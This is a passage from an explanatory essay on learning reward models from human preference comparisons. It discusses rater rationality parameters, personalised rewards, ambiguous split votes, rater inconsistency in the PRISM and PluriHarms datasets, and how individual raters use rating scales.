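This is the two-option Boltzmann formula with β set to 1. Training finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

This formula treats disagreement among raters as chance because they all share r and β. Developers may also remove the disagreement before fitting the reward. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), they commonly combine the raters' choices by majority vote or a similar rule, so if two out of three raters prefer an answer, the resulting data omit the third rater's choice.

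Pooling can distort the inferred reward even when everyone has the same values. In the earlier example, half the group has a β of 0.5 and half has a β of 3, and the group picks the better of two options 1 unit apart about 79% of the time. The same group might compare three answers, where A is 1 unit better than B and B is 1 unit better than C. A single Boltzmann model fitted to those two comparisons predicts that the group will pick A over C 93% of the time, but the group does so 86% of the time, so no single β fits all three comparisons.

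### One reward and a β for each rater

One remedy keeps the common reward and gives each rater j their own β:

Pⱼ(y₁ over y₂) = σ(βⱼ × [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]).

This approach takes the methods that estimate demonstrators' skill and applies them to comparisons. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) assumed each rater's β was known and asked which rater to consult next. They simulated 21 raters, with βs spaced evenly from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants described by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. After each answer, the method picked the rater expected to reduce its remaining error most. Over 100 questions, this worked better than always asking the most rational rater, asking one at random, or always asking one with a β of 1.

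It is often better to ask a less rational rater than the most rational one, because mistakes reveal how close two options are. If A is better than B by either 0.5 or 1 unit, someone with a very large β picks A every time. Someone with a β of 1 picks it 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 73% if it is 1, so with enough of their answers we can tell which gap is right. But this works only if their choices of B are mistakes. When the options are restaurants, those choices could easily be a matter of taste. Barnett and colleagues leave raters with different rewards to future work.

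Freedman and colleagues extended the idea to a system that must act while it learns. In their main simulation, the system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are most relevant. The professors' βs are 0, 0.01 and 50. In 25 runs on each of 20 versions of the task, a system that chose when and whom to ask earned more reward than the alternatives and learned the values most accurately. A system that could not choose which professor to ask usually failed to find the best conference.

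The researchers also estimate the βs from raters' choices between the same two options, which reveal the ratios of the βs, as in the canteen. In simulations with true βs of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. This was a fairly easy test, because they rescaled the estimates so that the larger was always 1.

A shared reward is much easier to accept in their second application, where the "raters" are three ways of testing for COVID-19: a symptom survey (β = 0.36), an antigen test (β = 1.32) and a laboratory test (β = 2.54). Whether someone is infected is a matter of fact, and the tests differ only in how reliably they detect infection. Raters who check a calculation are in much the same position, but raters who judge tone or political balance may not be.

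The noise can also depend on the prompt. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) divide the reward gap by a noise level that varies between prompts. Choices alone show only the ratio of the gap to the noise, the same confound as between taste and scale, so they also use raters' statements of how strongly they prefer an answer. In two tests, a judging model chose the resulting language model's answers over those of a conventionally trained one 68% and 65% of the time. Their method also corrected for answer length, and they warn that the fitted noise levels may reflect things other than uncertainty among raters.

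In the model of Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, β depends on characteristics of the rater, such as age or gender, and may be negative. If z stands for these characteristics, then

β(z) = ψ₀(z) + γ₁ψ₁(z) + γ₂ψ₂(z) + …,

where the researcher chooses the functions ψ in advance and estimates the coefficients γ together with the reward. The first term has no coefficient, and this is what allows the method to separate β from the reward, provided that the other terms cannot reproduce it. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time. The simulated raters followed the method's own model exactly, so the test checks the statistics but not the assumption that real raters share a reward.

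### One choice rule and a reward for each person

The other remedy keeps β the same for everyone and gives each user u their own reward:

Pᵤ(y₁ over y₂) = σ(rᵤ(x, y₁) − rᵤ(x, y₂)).

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates why one might model users' preferences separately. If one user prefers formal answers and another prefers casual ones, a pooled model scores both styles about the same and satisfies neither user.

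Few people will rate enough answers to train a whole reward model, so these methods share information between users. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of reward functions R₁, …, R_B from everyone's choices and describes each user by a list of weights:

rᵤ = wᵤ₁R₁ + … + wᵤ_B R_B.

With five such functions, learning a new user's reward requires estimating only five numbers. The fit will still be poor for a user whose tastes do not resemble any combination of the five functions.

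*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) also uses weights, but requires them to be zero or more and to add up to 1, and includes a separate noise level. Suppose the log-odds of Ana's choices rise by 2.1 for each unit of accuracy and by 0.9 for each unit of brevity, and Ben's rise by 0.7 and 0.3. Both then have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and Ben is three times as noisy as Ana. Making the weights add up to 1 assumes that everyone cares equally in total, as in the warehouse robot experiment. Because weights cannot be negative, the model can represent a user who dislikes brevity only if another of its reward functions favours long answers.

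*PerSPL* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to all of a user's scores for a prompt changes no prediction, so the scores do not show whether Ana or Ben is better off with a given answer.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied whether a network can infer a new person's reward from a few of their choices without further training. They proved that a simple one-layer network can keep making wrong predictions no matter how many choices it is given. They propose adding response times, which carry information about the strength of a preference, and report that this substantially improves results on synthetic and real data.

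They present the failure as a limit of binary choices, but the proof seems to show only a limit of their network, which averages a person's choices and applies one fixed linear rule to the average. In the same model, an ordinary logistic regression on a person's choices would recover that person's reward, given enough varied comparisons, because everyone's β is fixed at 1.

### A consistent dissenter

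Suppose ten people each compare a short and a long answer to each of 100 similar questions. Ana and eight others pick the short answer 80% of the time, while Ben picks the long one 80% of the time. The table shows what each kind of model infers if the nine have a β of 1.

| Model | Ben's β | Inferred preference for short answers | Effect of Ben's votes on the others' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pooled | 1 | 1.05 for everyone | Weaken the preference |
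| Shared reward, β at least zero | 0 | 1.39 for everyone | None |
| Shared reward, β of either sign | −1 | 1.39 for everyone | Support the preference |
| Separate rewards | 1 | 1.39 for the nine, −1.39 for Ben | None |

In the second row, as in the canteen, lowering Ben's β cannot bring his predicted share of short answers below 50%, so the model sets his β to zero. This treats his choices as random, though they are firm and predictable, so his 100 votes have no effect on the inferred reward.

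The third row fits Ben's choices perfectly but is worse for him than pooling, where his votes at least move the common reward towards the answers he chose. If his β is −1, he tends to pick the worse answer, so each vote he casts for a long answer is evidence that the short one is better. His 80 votes for long answers then count exactly like Ana's 80 votes for short ones.

A single β can also remove Ben's influence on questions where nobody disputes his judgement. Suppose half of the questions are about accuracy, and he agrees with the other raters on 80% of those. If the reward gaps are equally large in both halves, he agrees with them on 50% of all the questions, and his estimated β is again zero. His votes on accuracy then get no weight either.

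If ten people split five against five, a model that allows negative βs fits equally well whichever five it treats as reliable. This is the same reversal of signs that no amount of behaviour can rule out, applied to half of the group. The choice has to come from something other than the votes, and in Liu and colleagues' model with rater-dependent β, it comes from the fixed term ψ₀. In their simulation, β is negative for the half of raters whose z is negative. If the researchers had started from −z instead of z, the same votes would have produced the opposite reward. A developer who applied the method to people's age or gender would therefore be deciding in advance, at least in part, which groups judge answers reliably.

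This does not show that separate rewards are correct. Ben may want long answers because he is new to the subject and needs the explanation, or because he wrongly believes that longer answers are more accurate. His votes are the same in both cases, but in the second a personalised model will keep giving him padding. Wrongly assuming separate rewards mainly harms Ben, whereas wrongly assuming a shared reward imposes the majority's taste on every user like him. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated βs may track seniority, education or cultural background, so that a system stops consulting some groups, and they recommend checking the estimates for this.

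### What a split vote can mean

Developers often have less information than in this example, because they do not know which votes came from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what such anonymous votes can reveal. For one question, let a rater's *lean* be the probability that they prefer answer A minus the probability that they prefer B. A rater may also have no preference, and if the form requires a choice, they toss a fair coin. Three numbers describe the group:

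- μ, the average lean;
- τ, the variance of the lean between raters, which measures stable disagreement;
- α, the average probability of having no preference.

The share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous votes determine μ, but they barely constrain α and τ. By the theorem, the same votes are compatible with every α up to 1 − |μ| and, for each α, every τ from zero up to 1 − α − μ². If the vote is split evenly, μ is zero, and α and τ can take any values that add up to 1 or less. The three extreme cases are α = 1 with τ = 0, α = 0 with τ = 1, and both equal to zero.

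| What lies behind a 50/50 vote | Two raters disagree | A rater disagrees with their own earlier vote | Raters abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses with uniform noise | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer might want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second, and ask a better question in the third. No analysis of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases, however many votes there are. Asking the same rater twice reveals τ, because the rate at which two raters disagree with each other exceeds the rate at which raters disagree with themselves by τ/2. Letting raters abstain reveals α. Saravanan and colleagues prove that both additions are needed to learn all three numbers. In simulations built to match the theorem, only a rule that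 used both additions chose the right response reliably.

Two of the ten raters, drawn at random, disagree on 38.5% of questions, and a rater asked twice gives different answers on 32%. The difference is only 6.5 percentage points, which the formula converts to a τ of 0.13. With 100 repeated votes, the standard error of the 32% alone is almost 5 points, so a single dissenter in ten would be easy to miss.

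The theorem also assumes that a rater's two votes are independent once we know the rater's lean. A rater who remembers their first vote and repeats it will look more stable than they are. So will a rater with no preference who always clicks the answer on the left, if the two answers appear in the same order both times.

τ can also be large when people want the same thing. Suppose half of the raters always pick A, and the other half prefer A too but click carelessly and pick it half the time. The leans are 1 and 0, so τ is 0.25. This exceeds the threshold of 0.15 that Saravanan and colleagues use in their simulations, so a developer following their rule would personalise, although everyone prefers A and the raters differ only in β. A developer can establish that tastes or systematic errors differ only by finding raters who consistently favour opposite answers.

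Even then, the opposition may come from a stable bias. If Ben believes that long answers are more accurate, he will pick the long one again next week. Saravanan and colleagues say that τ can reflect different values, different scoring standards or different understandings of the task. Repeated ratings can therefore rule out uniform noise, but they don't settle whether raters share a planner or a reward. To help tell these apart, a developer could show Ben the factual errors in a long answer and let him reconsider, much as experimenters let people revise inconsistent choices.

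### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice also hides cases where a rater likes both answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts drawn from topics in local online discussions. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three people. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other acceptable answers.

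The 79% is weaker evidence of shared support than it seems, because it mostly reflects how readily people accepted answers. The participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support.

The written reasons are more informative, because many rejected alternatives made sense from a local or practical point of view. Chua and colleagues use the date of Malaysia's independence to illustrate the general problem. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Two raters who know this and want the same thing from an answer can still pick different dates because they understand the question differently.

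### Raters who disagree with themselves

In most datasets used for training, nobody rates the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found two that allow some comparison. PRISM contains scores given to language model answers by 1,500 people in 75 countries, and PluriHarms contains ratings by 100 people of how harmful various prompts are. Both use scales of up to 100 points. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

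In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and answer were identical both times. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 57% of these cases the rater had no real attitude to report, and that in 32% the rater had made up a preference on the spot. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages describe only cases selected for being inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' reading of each one.

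PluriHarms shows that wording can affect ratings. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100, the maximum, in one wording and 0 in another.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that many ratings may not express preferences, and that developers should check this before deciding how to combine them. This challenges both readings, because if a rater has no view about a greeting, neither a personal reward nor a personal β describes what produced the score. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against using a low β to cover such cases, even though it also predicts inconsistent answers. A single noise parameter would treat a person with no preference like a person whose preference depends on the wording, although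 developers should discard the rating in the first case and improve the question in the second. They also note that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

Most similar pairs received similar scores, so much of what raters report is stable. But the repeat formula requires knowing how often raters disagree with themselves and how often they disagree with each other, and neither dataset measures both for the same comparisons. The share of disagreement that comes from stable differences therefore remains unknown.

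In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the noise is biased towards leniency. Another explanation is that someone who scores almost everything between 90 and 100 can hardly be inconsistent by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. If more raters keep to the top of the scale than to the bottom, strict raters will look more consistent even if everyone is equally careful. Removing inconsistent raters would then discard the views of people with more lenient values, much as a β of zero discards Ben's. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

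### Different uses of the rating scale

Scores bring a further difficulty, because people use the same scale differently. Ana may give good answers 60 and bad ones 40, while Ben gives the same answers 95 and 20. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models the score that rater j gives an answer as

score = aⱼ × r + bⱼ + noise,

where r is the score from a shared reward model, aⱼ is how far the rater spreads their scores, and bⱼ is the score they give an answer with an r of zero. Raj estimated a and b for 1,394 people in PRISM who had each given at least six scores, and pulled each estimate towards the average, more strongly when there was less data. This reduced the typical error in predicting a person's other scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or by 8.6%. The same method reduced the error by 9.7% in PluriHarms.

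Much of the improvement remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information. The improvement therefore came largely from knowing whether a person tends to score high or low, which reveals little about what they like. Age, education and other recorded characteristics could not replace a person's own ratings. Of the relationships tested, only the one between gender and b was statistically reliable, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

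The correction left the accuracy of predicted choices unchanged at 68.3%. This was inevitable for anyone whose a is positive, because stretching or shifting their scores cannot change which answer scores higher. So two people can give very different scores without disagreeing about any comparison. The spread a is ambiguous in the same way as β. Ben's wide range may mean that he cares more about the difference between the answers, or only that he likes extreme numbers.

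A rater who consistently disagreed with the shared reward would have a negative *a*. Raj found one such person among the 1,394, with an estimate only slightly below zero. This suggests that few people in PRISM reject the common standard altogether, although the method pulls unusual estimates towards the average and may hide some who do. A rater can also have a positive *a* overall and still dissent on particular subjects. For example, someone could oppose the majority on every political question but, like nearly everyone, prefer clear answers to garbled ones.
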